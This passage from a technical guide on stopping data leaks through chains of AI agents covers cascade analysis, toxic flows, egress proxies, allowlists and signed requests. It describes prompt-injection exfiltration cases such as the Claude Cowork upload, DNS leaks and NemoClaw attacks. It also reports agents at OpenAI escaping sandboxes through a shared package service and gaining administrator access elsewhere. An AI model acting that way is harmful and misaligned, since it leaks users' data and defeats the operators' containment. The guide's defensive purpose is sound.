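The 1987 document includes a quick test called the *nesting condition*. A network passes if, for every pair of computers, one computer's range of levels lies wholly inside the other's or the two ranges share no level. Systems A and B fail because they share Secret and each has a level that the other lacks. The test doesn't account for which computers are connected, so some harmless networks also fail.

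Millen (1991), in *The Cascading Problem*, explains that passing the test rules out a cascade when all the levels can be ranked in a single order, and gives a counterexample for levels that can't. Company data can rarely be ranked this way, since payroll files are neither above nor below customer files, so a company shouldn't rely on the nesting condition.

Millen's exact method is a search much like the one above, but each arrow has a difficulty score. Each point on his map is one level on one computer. Moving information across a link or up a level has a score of zero, because the rules allow it. The score for moving it down a level is the difficulty of defeating that computer. A path's score is the highest single score on it, and a cascade exists if the lowest-scoring path falls below the difficulty that the risk of the total drop would justify.

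Millen gives a drop from Top Secret to Secret a risk of 2, from Secret to Confidential a risk of 1, and from Top Secret to Confidential a risk of 3. If Systems A and B are each just strong enough for their own range, the path through both costs the larger of 2 and 1. That is 2, which is less than 3, so there is a cascade. To find the cheapest path between every pair of points, the program considers each point *k* in turn as a stop on the way from *i* to *j*:

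```
cost(i, j) = min( cost(i, j), max( cost(i, k), cost(k, j) ) )
```

If a route is only as difficult as its hardest step, defeating a second computer adds no difficulty unless it is the harder of the two. The matching assumption in the three-hop example is that an attack that passes one hop passes them all, so the chance of passing all three is 30 percent rather than 2.7 percent. Millen calls the hardest-step rule a worst case and cites T. M. P. Lee's argument that two computers with independent flaws can resist attack about as well as one computer from the next grade up. But Lee also found independence difficult to demonstrate, since two computers may run the same operating system or repeat the same flawed design. It is similarly difficult to show that agents sharing a model have independent flaws.

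Millen also shows that a network without a cascade can't safely be treated as a single approved computer. He connects System A to a stronger computer approved for all three levels, which creates no cascade. He then connects a third computer, approved only for Secret and Confidential, to the strong one. Now a file can drop to Secret on System A, pass through the strong computer without changing level, and drop to Confidential on the third. A company that adds a fourth agent to three approved ones therefore has to search the whole map again. A well-defended agent in the middle of a route adds no protection if it only passes files along, because the attacker never needs to defeat it.

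Detection is fast even for large networks. Horton, Cooper and colleagues (1993) gave an algorithm whose running time grows with the number of levels times the cube of the number of computers. Horton's *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gave a faster one for levels that follow a single ranking. Its running time grows as *CD*² + *LD* for *C* computers, *D* levels and *L* links. With 1,000 computers, five levels and 10,000 links, the newer algorithm takes on the order of 75,000 steps and the older one about five billion.

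#### Removing cascades at the least cost

Deciding what to remove is harder. Horton and colleagues proved that removing every cascading path within a given budget is NP-complete, even in a restricted form of the problem. No known method is guaranteed to solve an NP-complete problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

*A soft constraint-based approach to the cascade vulnerability problem* (Bistarelli, Foley and O'Sullivan, 2005) presents a method that first lists all the cascading paths, which is itself an NP-hard problem. From that list, a program can quickly find a set of links to cut in which every cut is needed, so restoring any one link would reopen a path. Such a set isn't always the smallest. In the paper's example, five links form four short cascading paths: links 1 and 2, links 2 and 3, links 3 and 4, and links 4 and 5. Cutting links 2 and 4 breaks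 all four paths. Cutting links 1, 3 and 5 also breaks them, and every cut is needed, but it takes three cuts instead of two.

These results matter less to a company whose map has only a few dozen arrows. With 40 arrows, there are 10,700 ways to remove one, two or three, and a computer can search the map again for each. The problem is also easier if the company wants none of its private data to reach any exit. Finding the least disruptive set of data arrows to remove is then a *minimum cut* problem, which standard software solves quickly. The problem becomes hard when some data may leave by some exits but not others.

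Either way, someone has to estimate how much cutting each link would disrupt the business, because the smallest set of cuts might include the one link it depends on. Abrams and colleagues note that cutting a link is practical only when operations don't need it. Their alternatives are to control what software gets onto the computers or to put a stronger computer on the path. Millen's counterexample shows that the stronger computer must be placed where the attacker has to defeat it.

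### Toxic flow analysis

Current tools apply the same idea to agents. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a *toxic flow* as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to an exit. Every tool in the sequence can be working as its designers intended.

Invariant Labs (2025), a research division of the security company Snyk, introduced *toxic flow analysis* to find these sequences before an agent carries them out. The analysis graphs the orders in which an agent could use its tools. It labels each tool by how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out, then scores the dangerous sequences. Because an agent chooses its tools as it goes, the analysis has to cover every combination, and twenty tools can be combined in over a million ways.

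The preview version is part of a scanner called MCP-scan and reads the agent setups on one computer, including those of Cursor and Claude Desktop. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.) *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommended that companies assess the technique and applied it to agents that communicate with one another. A later update extended the advice to the skills that agents load for particular tasks.

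A scan of this kind can save much of the work of listing tools. But if it covers only the records agent's computer, it will find private data and untrusted notes but no route to the outside, because the hourly job is a script that may run on another machine and isn't one of the agent's tools. One remedy is to mark the output folder as an exit when analysing the records agent, and the inbox as a source of both private and untrusted content when analysing the publishing agent. Analysing either agent alone should then raise a warning.

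### Meta's Rule of Two

A simpler check comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on the lethal trifecta. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

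An agent that needs all three in one session must have a person approve its actions or be subject to some other reliable check.

The research agent has A and C. So does the publishing agent, if its inbox counts as untrusted. The records agent has A and B, and whether it also has C depends on what "change state" means. Saving a report changes the state of a folder, so on a strict reading the records agent breaks the rule. That reading correctly flags the records agent, but it would also require supervision for almost any agent that reads outside text and private data and saves its work. Meta's examples of C are mostly actions such as sending an email, paying a deposit or changing a production system, so a reviewer who has those in mind would probably pass all three agents.

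The limit to one session causes a similar problem. Meta treats a new session, with an empty context, as a fresh start. But files and saved memories outlast a session, so untrusted text from Monday's session can end up in the same context as private data on Tuesday. Meta also allows an agent to browse the web and then, in the same session, permanently lose its connection before it opens private systems. This is safe only if nothing the agent writes afterwards reaches another agent that is still connected.

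The rule therefore has to cover the chain as well as each agent. A quick check is to group all the agents connected by any arrows, combine their properties, and look more closely at any group that has all three. Like the nesting condition, this will flag some harmless systems. If the company removed the hourly job, the research agent and the records agent would still form a group with A, B and C, but data would flow only towards the records agent and could not get out. The route search accounts for the arrows' direction, so it should decide the doubtful cases. Meta adds that an agent can satisfy the rule and still leak data through its own mistakes, another reason to run the second search.

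### Arrows missing from the map

A search can't find a route if one of its connections is missing from the map. File-syncing programs are easy to overlook because they run in the background, often under an employee's account. If someone set up a cloud drive to mirror the records agent's output folder to a laptop, a coding agent on that laptop can read those files, even though no design document shows the connection. Backup programs and search indexes can create similar connections.

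Local services are another common gap. Cohen and colleagues list package managers, build services, emulators and local databases among the programs that can do work for an agent outside its sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents in internal training and evaluation ran in separate sandboxes but shared a service for fetching software packages. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards for these runs. The agents used the service to communicate between sandboxes and to make internet requests that they could not make directly. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

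A map based on the service's purpose would have shown only arrows from the service to the agents. It would have left out that the agents could also write to the service, and that the service could send requests to the internet for them. Together, these connections let the agents use it as a shared folder and as a way to send data out. No outsider directed the agents, so a search for untrusted influence could have missed this route even on a complete map. The search that includes every agent would have found it.

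Secure transfer tools can hide a route in a different way. Millen describes two computers that communicate through encryption devices. The devices deliver an attacker's file intact, as they should, so the map needs a direct arrow between the two computers, as if the devices weren't there. An analyst who draws the devices as very strong computers may wrongly conclude that an attacker would have to defeat them. An encrypted file-transfer service between two agents should be mapped with the same direct arrow.

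Some routes don't exist yet when a company draws its map. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents often start other agents, use new tools and make new connections while they work. Fixed rules suit systems whose agents and paths are known in advance, but the paper leaves systems that change as an open problem. A company can still map what an agent has permission to create. If the records agent can start a subagent with network access, the map should show that route from the start.

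People also copy files by hand. Millen considers staff who carry tapes between two unconnected computers, and argues that if they do this routinely, the risk of a cascade may apply to those computers too. This was a reply to people who took such copying as evidence that cascades were nothing new and needed no special attention. By the same test, copying by memory stick, email attachment or pasting between windows belongs on the map if it happens every week. Removing an arrow from the map can create a new manual route. If the company stops the hourly job but the site still needs its totals, an employee may well start copying the whole folder by hand.

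## Restricting what can leave

Every route on the company's map ends at an exit, and a control there works the same way whether data leaves because of an attack, a shortcut or a mistake. The records agent should have no network exit. The research agent needs to fetch web pages, and the publishing agent needs to reach one site. Ordinary network software can enforce these limits if the agents can't change it.

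### Closing the network first

The safest starting point is an agent with no network connection. Anthropic's deployment guide describes running the agent in a *container*, an isolated environment on a shared computer, with networking switched off so that any direct connection to another computer fails. If the agent needs outside access, the operator adds a single channel to a *proxy*, a program that checks each request and either forwards or blocks it. In the cloud, a firewall can block all outgoing traffic except to the proxy.

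The proxy must run outside the agent's control, and the network must block any traffic that bypasses it. Many programs find their proxy through a setting, which a model that can run commands can delete. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, makes the same point: "Proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment." Its sandboxes block direct traffic at the network level. At start-up, each sandbox tests the block by trying to reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which can provide credentials, and abandons the run if the service responds.

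A block may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and it then covers shell commands but not the tool that fetches web pages. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also defaults to running commands unprotected if the sandbox can't start, and to letting the model request to rerun a blocked command outside it. Administrators can change both defaults, but for something like the records agent it is simpler to put the whole program in a container with no network.

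### Name lookups

To reach a website, a program first looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The lookup itself can carry data, because a domain's owner receives lookups for names under that domain, and a program can put any text in such a name.

Researchers found this gap in two products in early 2026. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had advertised one mode of its code interpreter for agents as completely isolated, but BeyondTrust (2026) found that it still allowed DNS queries. AWS has since closed the route. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described how a single malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and uploaded files through the environment where ChatGPT runs code. This leak also used DNS, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI closed the path on 20 February, and there is no evidence that anyone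 used it maliciously.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends limiting agents to trusted DNS servers. That helps, but a trusted server may still forward a query for an unfamiliar domain name to the domain's owner. Blocking all lookups from inside the sandbox and leaving them to the proxy is safer. Claude Code's proxy looks up a name only after finding it on the approved list. It then refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses, so an approved name can't be used to reach other services on the same machine.

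### Credentials outside the sandbox

A proxy can also hold the agent's credentials and attach them to requests after the requests leave the sandbox. In Claude Code, a command can use a placeholder instead of a real key. The proxy swaps in the real key only on requests to hosts the key's owner has named. If the owner has named none, the proxy swaps it in on requests to every approved host. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the swap, because otherwise it can read little more than the destination's name.

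The cloud version of Claude Code uses a proxy to restrict where the agent can write with Git. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the agent holds a limited credential that works only with the proxy. The proxy checks which repository and branch the agent is writing to, then adds the real GitHub token.

None of this protects the customer records themselves, which have to be inside the records agent's sandbox for it to do its work.

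### Choosing destinations for all the data that can arrive

An *allowlist* is a list of the only destinations an agent may send data to. It can prevent leaks even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) had a small model summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send out a secret. The secret leaked in all 30 runs with no defence, and in 57 percent of runs when the model's instructions included a warning and tags marked the page as untrusted. An allowlist stopped every leak, although the agent tried to send the secret every time. The researchers deliberately chose an attacker's address that no sensible allowlist would include, so the test didn't cover attackers who use an approved address.

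An agent's allowlist should be based on all the data that can reach the agent, which is often more than its owner gave it. For example, giving the research agent access to the whole web is risky if the records agent can write to the notes folder, even though the research agent's own permissions don't include private data. Customer details could then be sent to any site the research agent can visit.

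The company can find out what private data an agent might receive by following the data arrows on its map backwards from that agent to the private sources. It should then choose where the agent may send data as if the agent could open those sources directly. If the work needs too many destinations for a short list, as web research does, the company has to remove the data arrow instead.

A list of allowed hosts may no longer be suitable once the agent has access to new data. A Claude Code user can save approval of a host for future sessions, and the host stays allowed even if someone later connects a new source of private data. NVIDIA advises against saving approvals at all, because a later attack can exploit a legitimate one.

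### An upload through an approved address

Nearly every isolated agent needs at least a connection to the company that runs its model. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, leaked files through that connection.

Cowork ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with access to little of the user's real one beyond a chosen workspace folder. Its allowlist had to include the address of Anthropic's API, the interface programs use to reach the company's models. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the flaw two days after Cowork's launch in January 2026, and Anthropic gave its own account in May.

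The attack began with a file in the workspace that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and used the attacker's key to upload them to Anthropic's file storage. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on its list. The attacker could then collect the files from their own account.

A destination check shows only whose computers will receive the data. Anthropic's computers serve all its customers, including any attacker who opens an account, and the same address accepts both model queries and file uploads. Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now prefers to regard each entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function it can reach through that address.

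To close the gap, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to the API only if they carry the token issued to that session, so it rejects any key that arrived in a file. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. The servers couldn't have checked the token because they can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer, and only the virtual machine has a record of where the request started.

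The fix therefore works only if the agent cannot tamper with a program in its own virtual machine. If a company gives each sandbox its own channel to an outside proxy, it could check the token at the proxy instead, since the channel identifies the sender.

Cowork kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, but this didn't help because the attacker supplied another key. A proxy that adds the right credential must also reject requests carrying any other. The records agent has the same weakness if its model runs elsewhere, since notes taken from the web could contain an outsider's key. Unless its one connection is tied to the company's own account, the agent can still communicate externally.

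### A pasted prompt

A more careful model might have refused the Cowork upload, but Anthropic's February exercise is a good reason not to count on that. A set-up step in the prompt asked Claude to read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same.

All 25 runs used the same prompt, so 24 out of 25 isn't a general failure rate. Still, Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have prevented the exfiltration, either an egress rule that blocks the request regardless of its purpose or a file restriction that makes the credentials inaccessible.

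After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the thread could pass the prompt to them. Anthropic added a unique marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

### Approved services as exits

Anthropic could fix the Cowork route because it issued the session tokens and knew which account the agent should use. Other companies' services can be harder to restrict. *Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) reports research by the security company Lasso on NemoClaw, NVIDIA's system for running the OpenClaw agent in a sandbox. NemoClaw's rules allow only named programs to connect to each destination, and both of Lasso's attacks complied with those rules.

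In the first case, a user asked the agent to start a project from a GitHub repository that turned out to be malicious. A script in it used GitHub's own command-line program, which the rules allowed, to send the attacker's repository a proposed change containing the agent's credentials. In the second, a malicious software package tested which combinations of program and destination were open, found that it could reach the chat service Discord, and sent out recent commands every few minutes. Pearl notes that such exits are interchangeable, so an attacker who finds Discord blocked can go back to GitHub.

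NVIDIA replied that the attacks were outside the scope of its vulnerability programme because it provides the sandbox to limit the impact of such attacks. Pearl answers that the sandbox didn't limit the impact of these. Lasso tested an early alpha version of NemoClaw and had to change four settings by hand, including one that let the second attack's program reach Discord. Later versions make most of those changes automatically, so the manual setup mainly affects the attacks' timeline and does less to weaken the argument.

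Pearl concludes that a fixed allowlist is "fundamentally insufficient" because it can't judge an agent's intent. Lasso sells protection for AI systems, and this conclusion seems too strong. A proxy that permits writing only to the company's own repositories, as Anthropic's Git proxy can, would have stopped the first attack without judging intent. But someone has to build such a check for each service, and an attacker can use any service that lacks one.

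PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) explains what several common entries permit. The table adds a narrower rule for each.

| Approved destination | Why people approve it | What else it permits | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The npm package library | Installing packages | Publishing a package that outsiders can read | Downloads only, from a company copy |
| GitHub | Fetching code | Writing to any public repository | Named repositories, with a check on writes |
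| Google Docs | Reading company documents | Filling in an outsider's form | A tool that opens only the company's documents |
| Every address under a cloud provider's domain | Reaching one storage area | Reaching storage that an attacker rents | The exact address of that storage area |

### Requests that only read

A rule that forbids uploads but allows reading doesn't stop leaks, because fetching a page means sending its address, which can contain private text. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites routinely log the addresses visitors request, so a site's owner can read the text there. The cloud version of Codex can restrict an agent to web methods meant for reading, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. This blocks ordinary uploads but not data in an address, and even Google's forms accept answers sent that way.

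OpenAI lets ChatGPT automatically fetch only addresses that a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found in public. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For any other address, ChatGPT must try a different site or ask the user. OpenAI chose this method over a list of trusted sites because many trusted sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a check on the first address can miss the real destination. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that people stop reading them.

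This rule would suit the research agent, which mostly needs public pages. Some data could still leak, since an attacker could publish many pages and learn something from which ones the agent opens.

Some exits don't involve a web request by the agent at all:

- **Messages:** Chat services such as Slack and Telegram fetch a preview of any link in a message. PromptArmor warns that an agent's reply can therefore leak data before anyone clicks.
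- **Logs:** In a case described by PromptArmor, an application blocked an agent's malicious output from reaching the user, but the leak then occurred through the logs of the AI service behind it.
- **Shared systems:** In September 2026, Check Point Research reported a hidden channel between different users' accounts inside ChatGPT's sandbox.
- **Other agents' inboxes:** The records agent's output folder is an exit because the hourly job empties it into the publishing agent's inbox.

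A firewall around the records agent would record no traffic when data leaves through the folder, so the company also needs a rule for the folder, such as allowing only files that contain totals in a fixed format.

### Separate proxies or one gateway

A company can give each agent its own proxy or send all agents' traffic through a shared one. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a shared proxy with a separate policy for each sandbox. Each policy is an ordered list of rules about the host, path and HTTP method, and the proxy blocks any request that no rule allows. It checks requests inside the encrypted connection, so it can allow one function of a service and block another. A sandbox can use a broad policy while software installs, then switch to a narrow one before the agent runs its first command.

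*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) combines a gateway with limits on each agent's network access. The sandboxes where agents run code usually have no outside access, and the tools that hold credentials sit behind the gateway.

A shared gateway gives security staff one set of logs and one program to update. They can also compare requests from different agents, which helps if an attacker splits data between them. But one fault in the gateway can expose every agent. Anthropic found that its standard isolation software held up while the allowlist proxy it built itself failed, so a company should be wary of writing its own gateway.

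A gateway with a single allowlist for all agents would be worse than separate proxies, because the records agent would gain the research agent's web access. The gateway must identify the sender of each request and apply that agent's policy. It also shouldn't store anything that one agent can write and another can read. The OpenAI agents that used a shared package service communicated this way.

### The cost in blocked work

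Tight limits also obstruct legitimate work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks at three levels of restriction. The first level had no limits, and the second removed administrator rights. The third added an allowlist of 205 domains, a mostly read-only file system and tighter privileges. At this strictest level, every agent's completion rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16 to 167 percent.

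The allowlist probably caused only a small part of the drop in success. On the 82 tasks that the researchers had shown to be possible under the strictest limits, agents succeeded 72.5 percent of the time with no limits, 66.9 percent without administrator rights and 65.1 percent at the strictest level. That last step added the allowlist and other limits, which together lowered success by 1.8 points. The allowlist alone made one of the 89 tasks impossible, because an approved site usually offered a substitute for what the allowlist blocked.

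Blocked connections were still the most common obstacle. They occurred in 500 of the 2,051 strictest-level runs with complete records, and those 500 runs averaged 10.5 refusals each. The agents seldom gave up. In two tasks studied closely, nearly all the extra cost came from building workarounds. That persistence is useful in a coding agent, but it may also lead the agent to find an unintended way to send data out.

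For an agent that can receive customer records, 205 domains is far too many, and a shorter list would presumably block more work. The study measured only how much the limits disrupted work, so it can't show how much safety they add. A company can reduce the disruption by first running the proxy in an audit mode like that of *Avalon-M1*, which logs the requests a policy would refuse but lets them through. Staff can then add the destinations the task needs to the list. Once the policy is in force, the *Avalon-M1* proxy gives a reason with each refusal, so tools fail at once instead of waiting for a reply.

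### When publishing is the job

The publishing agent must be able to post to the company's public site. Its proxy can restrict it to that site, the company's account and the function for creating posts, which would stop it from uploading customer details to an outsider's account. But a post that contains customer details uses the same site, account and function as any other post, so the proxy will let it through.

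The proxy could also search each post for customer details. That would catch a report copied by mistake, but an attacker can have the agent change the data's form. When Lan and colleagues tested splitting a secret into four parts, the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 26 percent of runs, down from 97 percent. An agent could also translate the details or work them into a story.

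OpenAI has a check for ChatGPT that detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, then asks the user or blocks the transfer. This suits an assistant that rarely needs to send such information. Everything the publishing agent posts goes to third parties, so the same check would interrupt every post. To let the agent post the totals but not the customer details, the company needs to know where the contents of a post came from and whether anyone agreed to release them. An ordinary web request doesn't include that information.

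## Controlling who can write to, start and empower another agent

The publishing agent's proxy can't tell whether a post contains totals or customer details, so the company also has to limit what the records agent can make the publishing agent do. The company must decide which files the records agent can write, whether a file can start the publishing agent, and whose rights the publishing agent uses when another agent triggers it.

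### Separate accounts and folders

Operating systems keep one user out of another's files, but this protects agents from each other only if each runs under its own account. Two agents that share an employee's account can usually change each other's files, even if the employee has told them to use separate folders.

NVIDIA recommends running a coding agent's whole environment under its own account where possible, and relying on the operating system to enforce the limits. An agent's own software can check a command before it runs but can't control other programs that the command starts, while the operating system's limits cover those programs too.

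Separate accounts also help show who wrote a file, because the operating system records each file's owner. The hourly job's copies normally belong to the job's own account, so the job should log the original owner of every file it copies.

Each agent also needs access to fewer folders than it usually gets. *Mounting* a folder makes it visible inside a container or virtual machine, and the operator chooses what programs there can do with it. Anthropic offers three modes in Claude Cowork: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. Mounting the notes folder as read-only for the records agent would stop it from passing customer details back to the research agent through that folder.

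The records agent needs somewhere to write its reports, so the company could give it a one-way *drop folder*, where the agent can add files and only the hourly job can collect them. The job would then deliver the files to an inbox that the publishing agent can read but not change. The job should move each file out of the records agent's reach before checking it, so that the agent can't alter it afterward. It should also rename each file, for example to a date and a number, so that nothing arrives under a name like AGENTS.md. The publishing agent should start its sessions in a different folder that only its owner can write to.

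With this arrangement, the records agent can no longer plant an instruction file or a settings file. But a report with a harmless name can still contain a request to publish customer details, and the publishing agent may follow that request when it opens the report. Because the folder is one-way, the records agent also gets no notice when the receiving side rejects a report, so a person would have to deal with the rejections.

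### Settings that no agent can change

NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block agents from writing to any agent's configuration files, including those inside the project. Nobody should be able to approve an exception from within the coding tool, so users have to change settings by editing the files by hand. Embrace The Red suggests a milder rule, that an agent propose its changes and ask before writing to files or folders whose names begin with a dot, where many programs keep their settings.

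The stricter rule seems better for agents that exchange files, because an unattended agent has nobody to ask. It is somewhat inconvenient for developers, who can no longer tell an agent to update its own instruction file.

The rule has to cover every agent's settings, because one agent can rewrite another's. Administrators of Claude Code and Codex can set security rules that a project's files cannot override, but according to Kaplan, neither product has any by default.

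Some sandboxes try to protect settings with a list of forbidden filenames. The list becomes incomplete whenever any program on the computer starts reading settings from a file that isn't on it. When Claude Code began to read AGENTS.md in September 2026, a list that protected only CLAUDE.md became incomplete, although nobody had changed the list or the project. Its maintainer has to follow every update to every agent, editor and build tool that might open the folder.

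An allowlist of folders is easier to maintain. The agent may write only in one place, and no program outside the sandbox loads settings or runs code from there. This suits the records agent, which writes only reports, but not a coding agent, whose job is to write files that other programs run. For coding agents, NVIDIA recommends putting the editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox as well, so a program that runs a planted file has the same limits as the agent that wrote it.

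Memory files are harder to protect because an agent loads them much as it loads instructions but also has to write to them. NVIDIA suggests destroying and recreating sandboxes, after each task or on a regular schedule, to stop material from accumulating. The publishing agent probably has little to remember between posts, so it could start each job with an empty memory. Logs are easier to protect because no agent needs to edit them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs.

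### Links and local services

Limiting which folders an agent can write to can fail even if the list of allowed folders is right. A *symbolic link* is an entry in one folder that points to a file or folder somewhere else. Suppose the output folder contains a link called "archive" that points to the publishing agent's settings. A program that checks only the text of the path will allow a write to "output/archive" because that path is inside the output folder. The operating system then follows the link and changes the settings.

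Anthropic advises resolving links before validating a path. The program first finds where the path actually leads, then checks whether that location is permitted. It must also write to the location it checked, because another program could replace the link between the check and the write.

If the hourly job follows links, a link in the output folder could make it copy a file that the job can read but the records agent can't. This would make the job a confused deputy. Reports don't need links, so the job can refuse them.

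Local services can also defeat file limits. Docker usually runs containers through a background service with administrator's rights. Any program that can send commands to this service can have it start a container with almost any folder on the computer attached. An agent could then change files outside its own limits, because the sandbox restricts the agent but not the service that does the writing. Cohen and colleagues' summary of sandbox escapes included this problem in three products. The safest remedy is to block the agent's access to the service. An agent that needs containers can have a separate Docker service inside its own virtual machine, with none of the main computer's folders attached.

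Other local tools need the same scrutiny. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers, the programs that connect Cowork to tools on the user's computer, out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were hard to audit and tended to break when it updated, and some needed to reach local programs such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like other software the user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow. An administrator who allows one should add it to the map with its own rights, which may be much broader than the agent's.

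### Settings that ran before the user trusted the folder

Coding agents commonly ask whether the user trusts a folder before working in it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user answered.

In the most direct case, a developer downloads a project to review a proposed change. The project's settings file defines a *hook*, a command that runs automatically at a certain point in the agent's work. Claude Code read the settings during start-up, before asking whether the developer trusted the project, so an attacker's hook could run even if the developer would have answered no. The other two cases had the same structure.

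Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything from the project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same computer as carefully as a request from the internet.

A prompt asking whether to trust a folder protects a person who opens an unfamiliar one. The publishing agent runs unattended, so its owner has to decide whether to trust a folder before files arrive in it. It is safer to load settings only from the owner's folder and never from the inbox.

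### Starting an agent with a signed request

If an agent starts whenever a file appears in a watched folder, any person or program that can save a file there can start it. That might include a file-syncing program or an employee reorganizing files. The file often also determines what the agent does next.

The company could instead let files sit in the inbox until a separate job request arrives. A small program with no model in it, here called the dispatcher, would check the request and only then start the agent. A request might look like this:

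```
sender:       records agent
receiver:     publishing agent
purpose:      post customer totals
file:         2026-12-05-01.txt
fingerprint:  (computed from the file's contents)
issued:       5 December 2026, 14:00
expires:      5 December 2026, 14:30
number:       48213
signature:    (computed from everything above)
```

The fingerprint, or *hash*, changes if anyone alters the file. The sender's software produces the signature by combining the request with a *private key*, a secret number that only the sender should have. The dispatcher holds a matching *public key*, which can verify a signature but can't create one. If anyone changes even a word of the request, the signature no longer matches.

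The dispatcher then works through these steps:

1. Look up the sender in a list of known agents, and refuse any that isn't there.
2. Verify the signature with that sender's public key.
3. Check that this sender may request this purpose from this receiver.
4. Check that the request has not expired and that its number is new.
5. Compute the file's fingerprint again and compare it with the one in the request.
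6. Start the agent with the task that its owner wrote for this purpose.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends most of these measures, including signatures on authorised instructions, a registry of agents, and a check that each message is intact and fresh. Without the freshness check, an attacker could save a valid request and send it again. The last step is a further precaution that prevents the sender from wording the task, so "purpose" must be chosen from a fixed set, not written as free text.

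| | Watched folder | Signed request |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start the agent | Anyone who can save a file there | Senders on the dispatcher's list |
| Who words the task | Often the writer of the file | The receiving agent's owner |
| If an old file arrives again | The agent may repeat the job | The dispatcher refuses the request |
| If someone alters the file on the way | The agent uses the altered file | The fingerprint doesn't match |
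| If an attacker controls the sender | The agent starts | The agent starts, if the purpose is on the list |

Signed requests require someone to issue and replace keys and to write a task for every purpose, and unusual jobs have to wait for a person. If the publishing agent only posts totals once a day, its owner could run it on a fixed schedule instead of by request. The records agent then could not control when the publishing agent runs, but it could still influence what that agent does through the files in the inbox.

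### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the records agent's private key signed that exact request. It is good evidence of who sent the request as long as nobody else has the key. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations share among several agents, protect badly or never change.

The signature does not prove that the records agent was doing its owner's work. In the leak, the records agent itself asks for publication after following an instruction from a web page, so its request would have a genuine signature, a fresh number and a correct fingerprint. If it gives its purpose as posting totals, the dispatcher will start the publishing agent, even though the file contains customer details.

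The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. This can expose an impostor or a tampered program, but an agent hijacked by prompt injection would still pass the test because the injection changes only what the model reads. The agencies describe a procurement agent whose broad permissions an attacker exploits through one of its tools. The audit logs look legitimate because every action takes place under the agent's real identity, and this delays detection.

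Keeping the private key in a signing service outside the sandbox makes the key harder to steal. But a hijacked agent can still request a signature from the service, as it would in its ordinary work.

Signed requests would stop some other attacks completely. A file that a website drops into a folder could not start an agent, nor could an old report restored by a backup program. In the example, signed requests also keep the attacker's wording out of the publishing agent's task, but not out of the report. If the task is simply to post whatever the report contains, the attacker doesn't need to give the publishing agent any instructions.

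### Whose rights the second agent uses

Once the publishing agent starts, it needs permission to act. It could use its own rights, the rights of the person it works for, or only the rights that it shares with the agent that called it. Suppose one manager is responsible for both agents, and that the rights are as follows:

| Right | Records agent | Publishing agent | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the delivered report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
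| Open customer records | Yes | No | Yes |
| Post to the public site | No | Yes | Yes |

If the publishing agent uses its own rights, the leak succeeds. The records agent has no permission to post, but it gets the data posted by using the publishing agent as a confused deputy. This rule also lets the totals reach the site as intended, which is probably why many companies would start with it.

Using the manager's rights doesn't stop the leak, and it also lets the publishing agent open customer records, so an attacker who controls that agent no longer needs the records agent. The rule is more useful when many people share one agent, because an employee who can't see salaries can't get the agent to fetch them. But it breaks unattended work, because no manager is present to lend rights when the hourly job runs at three in the morning. The company could leave the manager's login with the agent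 permanently, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, warns against this kind of sharing because no one can then tell from the records whether the person or the agent acted.

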